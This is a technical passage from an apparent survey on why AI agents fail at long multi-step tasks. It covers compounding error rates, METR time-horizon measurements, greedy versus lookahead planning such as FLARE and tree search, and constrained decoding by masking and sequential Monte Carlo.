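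Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run. It hurts performance in tasks where the agent could still recover, because it makes further errors more likely just when the agent needs to notice and repair one. Sinha and colleagues report that it is also a significant cause of failure on more realistic agent benchmarks, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

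The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have directed them more toward a correct result than a likely continuation. The program also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they worked out each turn afresh, which could also explain the result. Removing the earlier turns helped models without such training too, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

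In another experiment, the models received all the words in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled more than 100. The table gives the largest number of words, L, that leading reasoning models of 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column converts L into an error rate, e, by solving (1 − e)ᴸ = 0.8.

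| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These results do not carry over to other tasks. A model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, so the steps do not strictly depend on one another, and it has to remember only a running total. Real agents also choose among many possible actions. The experiment still refutes the idea that language models in general can perform only a few dozen steps reliably.

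### A limit in the architecture?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that there is such a limit when a model has to keep track of a complicated state exactly, and that it comes from the model's architecture. Their main test is a puzzle in which the model turns one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target solves every such puzzle, but the model has to remember the current order after every swap. The shortest solutions took between 1 and 60 swaps, and a program checked whether the model's moves produced the target.

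Across twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% when the shortest solution was between 19 and 31 swaps long. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Guo and colleagues fit this decline with an error rate that rises along the run:

e(d) = ε₀ + γd/L_eff

GPT-4o's error rate is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step taken so far. If the rate stayed at 2%, the chance of success would fall to 50% after 34 steps. With the increase, this happens after 22 steps.

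They then gave the models access to a program that solves the puzzle exactly. The next table compares the two conditions on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

| Model | Written reasoning alone | With the solver | Swaps at 50% accuracy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 87.9% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
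| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |

Across all twelve models, accuracy was 17% to 42% without the solver and 76% to 94% with it. The models made the remaining errors when passing the puzzle to the solver or copying back its answer. This is good evidence for handing such work to a tool, but little evidence of why the models fail without one, because the solver does the whole task.

The main evidence against the architecture comes from attempts to fix the problem in other ways. Encouraging the models to reason longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and telling them the length of the shortest solution raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Further training on 5,000 ideal solutions raised it by only 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that training cannot remove the limit. But they tried further training on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that larger models and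 more data are needed to tell whether the limit comes from the model's capacity or from too few examples.

Their proposed mechanism is also uncertain. They estimate that a model of GPT-4o's size could in principle distinguish about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, while 16 items can be ordered in only about 2⁴⁴ ways, so total memory is not the obstacle. They suggest that attention spreads over more text as the reasoning grows, which makes the current state harder to read. The spread they measured accounts for roughly 11% of the required rise in errors, and they attribute the rest to weakening attention to key tokens, which they did not measure. Among four open models, wider networks lasted longer, but parameter count predicts how long a model lasts at least as well as width does.

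Two comparisons suggest that training matters too. The small reasoning model o3-mini reached 31 swaps, more than the larger o3 (29), a result Guo and colleagues attribute to how o3-mini reasons. In the adding task, DeepSeek's reasoning version completed more than 15 times as many steps as the version that answered directly. The range of 19 to 31 is best read as a measurement of these models on this kind of puzzle. Guo and colleagues describe their figures as indicators that change with the prompt format. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' figures are lower bounds.

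### How long a task frontier models can finish

Most real tasks have no agreed number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR gives agents a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a horizon in hours can't be converted into the L of the compounding formula.

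METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports time horizons of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days. These estimates were very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. By May, its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit, although the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

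In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

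The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's earlier analysis but treated the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between individuals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

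Horizons are much shorter on the work that AI companies give their own agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas much real work depends on background knowledge that the agent lacks.

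The gap is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those for comparable models on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of task and depend on an extrapolation from general benchmark scores. They are also sensitive to tasks that an agent can't do however short they are, for example because it lacks access to a system. If 15% of tasks are impossible for the agent, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

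A user also can't tell from a 50% horizon whether the model will succeed at a particular task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third. An average success rate near one half therefore hides the difference between tasks the model does dependably and tasks it cannot do, much as the average error rate hid the difference between the two kinds of run in the earlier example.

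METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones. The compounding formula gives a rough idea of how much shorter a 99% horizon could be. If the error rate is constant, the task length at 80% success is about a third of the length at 50%, and the length at 99% is about 1/69 of it, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. In the swapping puzzles, where the fitted error rate rises along the run, GPT-4o's estimated limit drops from 22 steps at 50% success to 2.4 steps at 95%.

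## What happens when each step is chosen by how good it looks

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail if its first step, chosen because it looked best, put the goal out of reach. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main reason language-model agents do badly on long tasks. They see step-by-step reasoning as taking whichever action looks best at the moment, and they argue that searching more widely in the same way does not make up for failing to look ahead.

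### A better-looking first step

Wang and colleagues call a policy step-wise greedy if, in every situation s, it takes the action a with the highest score û(s, a):

π(s) = argmaxₐ û(s, a)

Choosing each step by how good it looks resembles greedy decoding, but with whole actions instead of tokens. Each action gets its own score, for example for how plausible it seems as a next step, and that score need not reflect what happens later.

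Suppose the travel assistant can book one of two flights to Porto, where the traveller will catch a train to Lisbon. The assistant gives the cheaper flight a higher score, but that flight lands after the last train has left. The assistant earns a reward of 10 if the traveller reaches Lisbon on time, and nothing for the booking itself.

| First action | Score | Reward for booking | Reward for the next step | Return |
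|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive flight | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy policy books the cheap flight and gets 0. The 10 could be any positive number, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. Proposition 3.1 uses this construction to show that whenever a score ranks one action above another, there is an environment in which following that score returns 0 while a better policy gets an arbitrarily high return.

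Beam search delays the choice by keeping the B best partial plans, ranked by their total score so far. With B = 2, it would keep both flights and could still find the train connection. But if there are two more cheap flights that also land too late, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, beam search keeps the flights with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. It discards the expensive one before reaching any reward that would show its value. A beam of four would keep the expensive flight, but adding two more flights like the cheap ones would push it out again. Proposition 3.2 generalises this to a beam of any width.

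A policy with lookahead simulates each booking and the step that follows, finds totals of 0 and 10, and books the expensive flight. According to Proposition 3.3, there are environments like this one, where one step of lookahead gives the best possible return and every policy that relies only on the scores gets nothing.

### How much the proofs establish

Each of these proofs fixes a score and then constructs an environment where following it fails. They show that no fixed score works in every environment, which is much weaker than showing that a language model's scores fail in the environments where people use it. If the score equalled the true long-run value of each action, the expensive flight would score 10 and the cheap one 0, and the greedy policy would be optimal. Choosing one step at a time therefore does harm only when the score measures long-run value poorly. Exact next-token probabilities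 already contain a long-run value term, but for the training distribution rather than for the user's goal.

The lookahead policy also has more information, because it can consult the environment's true transitions and rewards, while the greedy policy has only the score. An assistant that had read the train timetable could give the cheap flight a low score without simulating anything.

Nor is one step of lookahead always enough. The proof of Proposition 3.3 adds up two rewards, one for the booking and one for the next step. An appendix by Wang and colleagues defines lookahead of depth k as adding up k rewards. By that definition, a policy of depth 1 would see 0 for both flights, break the tie by score and book the cheap one. The same appendix proves that a delayed enough reward defeats any fixed depth. If a run has H steps and R_max is the largest reward for one step, the worst-case loss is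 at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a run of 41 steps, looking three steps ahead can miss ten of the largest rewards, and looking seven steps ahead can still miss five.

### Is written reasoning greedy?

Wang and colleagues count ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as step-wise greedy, but whether it is greedy in the harmful sense depends on whether the futures a model describes affect what it does. For example, a reasoning model might write that the cheap flight lands at 23:40 and the last train leaves at 23:15, and book the other flight for that reason. That choice takes the future into account, so it is greedy only in the harmless sense that the model took the action it rated highest.

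*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers collected 9,696 complete reasoning texts from 14 models. They used GPT-5 to convert each text into a tree of the moves the model had considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on.

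They then tried to predict each model's actual move from its tree, using a formula that rated a board by counting features such as unblocked lines of two or three pieces. A full-tree version applied the formula at the ends of the tree and worked backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. A myopic version rated only the board right after each candidate move. The myopic version made better predictions for all 13 models with enough data. When only one version predicted the model's actual move, it was the myopic version 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. A third version could give the deeper moves any weight between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to 0 for every model.

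Chen and colleagues tested cause and effect by deleting parts of three models' reasoning and having the models choose again. They always deleted the final statement of the decision along with the passages in the table.

| Also removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0–2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Only the deeper lookahead about the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |
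| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |

The written reasoning clearly influenced the choice, but almost entirely through the immediate assessment of each move, so the greedy description fits this game fairly well.

The models still take some account of the future, because even the myopic formula values an unblocked line of three, which matters only because of what could happen next. A short assessment can also state the conclusion of a longer analysis, in which case deleting the analysis would change little. Chen and colleagues add that ignoring distant moves may be sensible if a model's predictions of the board become unreliable several moves ahead. GPT-OSS-120B still benefited from more reasoning, considering more moves and winning more games at high effort than at medium effort. Across models, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, while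 depth made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for that number. The study covers one game and only models whose full reasoning is available.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested their argument on questions that an agent answers using knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, the agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the director's birthplace. In the two main question sets, WebQSP and CWQ, answers are usually one to four links away. Every graph contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. The default model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and old by the standards of 2026.

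The researchers kept the model and the scoring the same and changed only how the agent chose links. The agent either took the best-scoring link, used beam search with eight partial paths, or looked two steps ahead. Accuracy fell quickly with distance for the first two methods and more slowly with lookahead.

The researchers also marked certain first steps as myopic traps, which are links that score among the highest but make the answer unreachable or much further away than another available link would. The table gives averages over CWQ, WebQSP and a third set, GrailQA. The last column shows results for FLARE, the researchers' own method.

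| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step method. Wang and colleagues attribute this to beam search adding up scores for how relevant each link looks, which strengthens the same bias at each step.

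Part of the contrast comes from the definition of a trap. Every trap is a high-scoring link, so a method that picks high-scoring links is bound to pick many traps. The first row therefore mostly shows how often this particular score is misleading, which would change with a better model or scoring prompt.

In another test, the researchers forced the agent's first step. They report that all methods did equally well after a correct first step and that all failed after a trap, which would mean that the first step explains nearly all the difference between methods. They give no figures for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their other results. On WebQSP, beam search chose a trap first in 69.9% of cases and reached the answer after only 12.9% of first errors. At best, it could then answer about 39% of the questions (30.1% + 69.9% × 12.9%), but its reported accuracy with the same model was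 at least 77%. Either the trap figures come from a harder selection of questions, or the researchers counted success differently in the two measurements.

### How FLARE chooses an action

FLARE (future-aware lookahead with reward estimation) is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It repeats four steps.

1. **Simulate.** From the current situation, a program follows a possible sequence of actions up to three steps deep. When it reaches a situation it has not explored, the language model proposes up to eight actions to try there.
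2. **Rate the run.** The language model compares the simulated run with others and rates it as a whole. If the program has already stored a very similar run, it reuses that rating.
3. **Pass the result back.** The program credits the rating to every action in the run. An action's value, Q(s, a), is the average rating of all the simulated runs that included it.
4. **Commit to one action.** After 16 simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest average and plans again from the new situation.

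During a simulation, the program picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 1.4 √(ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

where N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the situation and N(s, a) is the number that took the action. Suppose that seven of nine simulations tried the cheap flight, with an average rating of 0.5, and two tried the expensive one, with an average of 0.4. The formula gives 1.23 for the cheap flight and 1.60 for the expensive one, so the program tries the expensive flight next. The second term keeps a few unlucky early simulations from ruling out a good action.

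The next table gives accuracy averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched or beat GPT-4o in all six comparisons when GPT-4o chose one step at a time. Besides differing in depth from the other methods, FLARE has the model compare whole runs with each other instead of scoring individual links, so better judgement may account for some of the gain.

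FLARE can need 16 rounds of proposals and 16 ratings for each action, where a single-step agent needs one round of proposals. Planning used about 21,000 tokens on average at the default settings, but about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy without the limit of eight proposals. Extra computation alone does not explain FLARE's higher accuracy, since beam search and two-step lookahead stopped improving at lower accuracy when given more tokens. Wang and colleagues reviewed samples of 50 failed runs and found that the single-step method and beam search failed mainly through early mistakes that looked like good steps, while FLARE more often got stuck in loops or stopped too soon.

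The comparison least favourable to Wang and colleagues' thesis comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Over 200 tasks, the simple agent loop ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time when it chose single steps and 77.8% with FLARE. A policy trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting, which they class as having partial lookahead, reached 77.4%, less than one task behind FLARE. In this game, at least, training worked about as well as explicit search.

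FLARE also requires a way to find out where an action would lead. This is easy in a knowledge graph, because following a link changes nothing and the agent can always go back. The travel assistant can't buy a non-refundable ticket, see how the trip turns out and then undo the purchase, so it would need a realistic simulation or a good prediction of the outcome.

### Search with stronger models

Tree search has also helped much more capable models. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) applied it to OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on ordinary computer programs. With GPT-5-mini, the search succeeded on 64.3% of tasks, compared with 54.3% for an agent that made three complete attempts and kept the best. Successful tasks took an average of 1,117 seconds with the search and 313 seconds without it, so the two methods did not have equal resources. With GPT-5.2, the search reached 77.3%,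 above the human level of about 72%.

Success depended heavily on how the search combined ratings from different runs. Tang and colleagues give each action the best rating found in any run that included it, whereas FLARE takes the average. When they switched to averages, success with GPT-5-mini fell from 64.3% to 45.4%. Suppose one of five ways to continue after an action succeeds and is rated 1, while the others are rated 0. The action's average rating is 0.2, even though an agent that knows the successful continuation can simply use it. The maximum is riskier when results depend on luck or the judge makes mistakes, because a single inflated rating can make a bad action look good. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that success often depends on how accurately the judge rates intermediate steps.

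In some tasks, the agent can test a plan instead of judging it. Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, searched over ways to turn a written problem into a program for an optimisation solver. They ran each program and used the result to score the decisions that had produced it. Testing matters here because a variable defined wrongly at the start can spoil every later version of the program. On one set of 100 problems, the final programs always met the constraints and found the best solution 92% of the time.

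An agent can predict the effects of its actions when trying them out is impractical. *MobileDreamer* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that looks ahead using short text sketches of the screens it expects. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, looking ahead raised the success rate from 60.5% to 65.8%, but each step took 1.9 times as long. Looking three steps ahead worked no better than two.

In all these systems, a program decides what to simulate and how to use the results. Models do much worse when they have to make these decisions themselves. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine text-and-image models an exact copy of their environment, where they could safely try out actions. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets. Average success fell for six of the nine models.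 GPT-5's average rose only from 47% to 48%, although its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the lake task and from 6% to 14% on the box task.

GPT-5 used the copy of the environment in only about 21% of its tasks. Forcing the models to use it produced worse results than leaving it optional, and runs with more simulations succeeded less often. Some models kept replanning without making progress, while others used a simulation to confirm an earlier guess. An agent therefore needs to be able to choose when to run a simulation and how to use the result, in addition to having an accurate model of the environment.

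Training on examples of lookahead does not necessarily teach a model to look ahead either. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out the states it expected and its estimated chance of success. When fine-tuned only on examples of such text, the model learned to imitate the form without making well-founded predictions, so they argue that training has to build the ability to predict first. In ALFWorld, *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) reports 70.7% success after fine-tuning on examples and 88.6% when training also used a model of the environment and the agent could vary how far it looked ahead. Adding tree search alone did not reach the higher rate.

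## Why a hard constraint is difficult to enforce token by token

Looking ahead can make an agent less likely to break a rule, but a hard constraint has to hold every time. Training alone cannot guarantee that, because a language model gives every token some probability. The network first computes a score ℓ(v) for each token v, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp ℓ(v) / Σ exp ℓ(w)

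where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so neither is p(v). Suppose only "Keep" and "Delete" are plausible, and training has pushed the score of "Delete" 10 below that of "Keep". Plain sampling will still write "Delete" about once in 22,000 attempts. With a gap of 20, it will do so about once in 485 million. The probability can become tiny but never zero, and the risk adds up over a long run.

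Greedy decoding avoids a forbidden token only while some other token ranks higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, give an example where the forbidden option ranks first. They asked a large DeepSeek model for programs in TileLang, a little-used language for graphics chips. In every sample the model wrote `T.Buffer`, which belongs to a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`. Prompting and fine-tuning can make such an error rarer, but they don't rule it out.

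### What masking guarantees

Masking removes the forbidden tokens. Before each choice, a program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token v in A is

q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summed over the tokens w in A

If "Delete" has a probability of 0.60 and "Keep" 0.10, forbidding "Delete" raises "Keep" to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

To enforce a rule about the whole text, the program has to decide which tokens to permit while the text is unfinished. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a partial text completable if at least one continuation satisfies the constraint. The mask permits a token only if the text stays completable, and permits the end-of-text token only if the text is already valid. Every text that reaches the end-of-text token is therefore valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves this for grammars, and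 the proof doesn't depend on how good the model is.

Masking out forbidden tokens at each step doesn't guarantee that the text will ever end. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JSON, a data format in which every opening brace needs a closing one. A model can keep opening braces, each of them permitted, until it reaches its token limit. According to *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), a larger limit may not help, because the mask doesn't indicate when to start closing them.

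### The exact rule

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid text. To see what it leaves out, let C be the event that the finished text satisfies the constraint, and let h(s) be the probability of C if the model continues normally from the partial text s. The exact probability of the next token v then follows from the rule used earlier to predict a successful agent, with a valid text counting as a success:

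p(v | s, C) = p(v | s) × h(s + v) / h(s)

Dividing by h(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor h(s + v) is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if v comes next. Masking uses only whether a valid ending exists after v. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches the exact rule at a given step only if h(s + v) is the same for every permitted token v.

Dang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three-bit strings. The model chooses each bit at random, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/3.

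| First bit | Ordinary probability | Chance that the rest works | Exact rule | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If the first bit is 0, two of the four possible endings are valid, but if it is 1, only "00" is. Masking allows both first bits and doesn't change their probabilities, so it produces 001 and 010 with probability 1/4 each and 100 with probability 1/2.

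All three strings satisfy the constraint, but the distortion does harm when masking forces the model through text to which it assigns low probability. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time but then writes the required "a" only 1% of the time. Masking produces "ba" in 40% of cases, while the exact rule produces it in about 6%.

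The exact rule is also the limit of the reward-based training described earlier as the penalty for invalid text goes to infinity. It does not change the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid texts, and these may not match the user's preferences.

### Why the missing factor is hard to compute

Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that no shortcut works in every case, even for a constraint as simple as "end after exactly L tokens".

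Their proof constructs a model that writes m random bits, each standing for the truth or falsity of one variable in a logical formula. If the bits make the formula true, the model ends the text. Otherwise it writes one more token first. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking a formula for given values is quick. The chance that the text ends right after the m bits is

(number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2ᵐ

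Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)", so the chance is 1/2. Anyone who could compute this chance quickly for every such model could also count the solutions of any logical formula, which is a standard hard problem. Even finding out whether the chance is above zero would show whether the formula has a solution.

The proof rules out a method that is always both fast and exact, but good estimates may still be possible for the language models people use, which are not built to encode logical formulas.

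The constraint itself can make enforcement harder. Many constraints can be written as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, changes state with each token, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. If each token leads to just one next state, counting the accepted texts of a given length is easy. If a token can lead to several states, exact counting is as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula, as Sun and Meel (2026) explain in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. Rewriting such an automaton so that each token leads to one state can make it exponentially larger.

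### Dead ends

A mask can still keep every text valid without computing h, as long as it can check whether a partial text can be completed without breaking a rule. Many simple masks check only whether a rule has been broken so far, so they allow dead ends, which are partial plans that break no rule yet but cannot be completed without breaking one.

Suppose the travel assistant has spent 450 of its 900 euros on the flight out. It still has to book a hotel and a flight home, and the cheapest flight home costs 200 euros.

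| Hotel | Spent after booking | Left for the flight home | Can the trip still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 euros | 630 euros | 270 euros | Yes |
| 240 euros | 690 euros | 210 euros | Yes |
| 300 euros | 750 euros | 150 euros | No |

A mask that only compares spending so far with the budget allows all three hotels. If the model picks the most expensive one, at 300 euros, 60% of the time, then 60% of runs leave too little money for a flight home. A program generating ordinary text could go back and choose again, but it can't undo a non-refundable booking. A mask that also sets aside 200 euros for the flight home rules out the 300-euro hotel.

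### When the check is cheap and when it is a search

For many grammars, checking whether a partial text can still be completed takes little computation. In a text of nested brackets, a program only has to remember which brackets are open, since it can always close them. If there is a token limit, the program must also track the fewest tokens that would complete the text. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a mask that permits a token only if the text could still be completed within the limit afterwards. Every output is then valid, and no mask with that guarantee can forbid fewer tokens. In the data formats tested, the limit could affect the choice of token only in the last 17 to 38 tokens. If even the shortest valid output is too long, the program can report this before it starts.

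The decoder in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) always keeps one complete, verified ending, so it doesn't need to compute the full set of safe tokens. It takes a token the model ranks higher only after finding a verified ending for that choice too. Otherwise, it takes the next token of the ending it has. The decoder can therefore always complete the output safely, though it may miss some good options.

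The trip budget is also easy to enforce when the agent only has to remember the amount spent, because a budget of 900 euros, counted in whole euros, has only 901 possible amounts. Each further thing to track multiplies that number. If the agent also has to remember which of 20 places it has visited, there are about a million combinations of places for every amount.

Schedules can be much harder. Suppose a traveller sets out at 9:00 to visit A, B and C, each an hour from the start and from each other. A accepts visitors all day, but the traveller must reach both B and C by 11:00. (Ignore the time spent at each.) Going to A first makes the schedule impossible to complete, because the traveller arrives at 10:00 and can then reach only one of B and C by 11:00. The order B, C, A works.

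*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2024) describes a mask that rejects a stop if going there next would make the vehicle too late for another. Checking the other appointments one at a time would not catch the mistake here, because B and C are each still reachable from A. To be sure that a stop is safe, a program must check whether some order of the remaining stops meets every deadline, and 15 stops have about 1.3 trillion orders. *LMask* (2025) notes that finding the exact set of safe next stops is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It contrasts this with deliveries limited only by a vehicle's capacity, where returning to the depot is always safe. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) makes the same distinction.

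NP-hardness describes the worst case, and solvers that work on whole plans can handle many practical schedules. But a mask that enforces the constraints token by token needs to solve part of the scheduling problem before each choice.

### Weighting many partial outputs

The simplest way to follow the exact rule is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards every invalid text. Each valid text takes 1/h attempts on average, where h is the probability, before the first token is written, that the text will be valid. If one text in a thousand is valid, that averages a thousand attempts.

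Sequential Monte Carlo divides the computation among many partial outputs, called particles. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which a program repeats three steps.

1. **Extend.** It adds a token to each particle, using masking.
2. **Reweight.** It multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. If the mask removed 90% of the probability, the weight falls to a tenth.
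3. **Resample.** When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so promising particles multiply and poor ones disappear.

On the three-bit strings, the weights exactly cancel the distortion.

| String | Probability under masking | Permitted probability at each step | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
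| 010 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running part of a program on a test case. Under mild conditions, the results approach the exact distribution as the number of particles grows, but no fixed number guarantees a close match, and each added particle requires more computation. Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, robot goals and molecules. It let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size, and it needed five to ten times fewer particles than methods that apply the constraint only at the end.

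The weights change only when the mask removes some probability. If the mask checks only past spending, a particle that includes the 300-euro hotel keeps its full weight until the plan reaches the flight home, which no longer fits the budget. Its weight then drops to zero. If every particle includes that hotel, all the weights drop to zero and the sampler has no particles left to continue from.

### Helper models that estimate the missing factor

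A helper model can supply the warning earlier. It is usually a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator with a fixed number of hidden states. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text and compute, for each state, the exact chance that the rest satisfies an automaton's constraint. Developers train the helper to imitate the language model, then multiply each next-token probability by the helper's estimate of h. A poor helper makes the text worse but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because its estimate is zero wherever no valid ending exists.

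Dang and colleagues combined such a helper with sequential Monte Carlo. The next table shows the share of database queries that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote correctly. The middle row gives results for a mask that accounts for the token limit.

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Limit-aware masking | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
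| Helper model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

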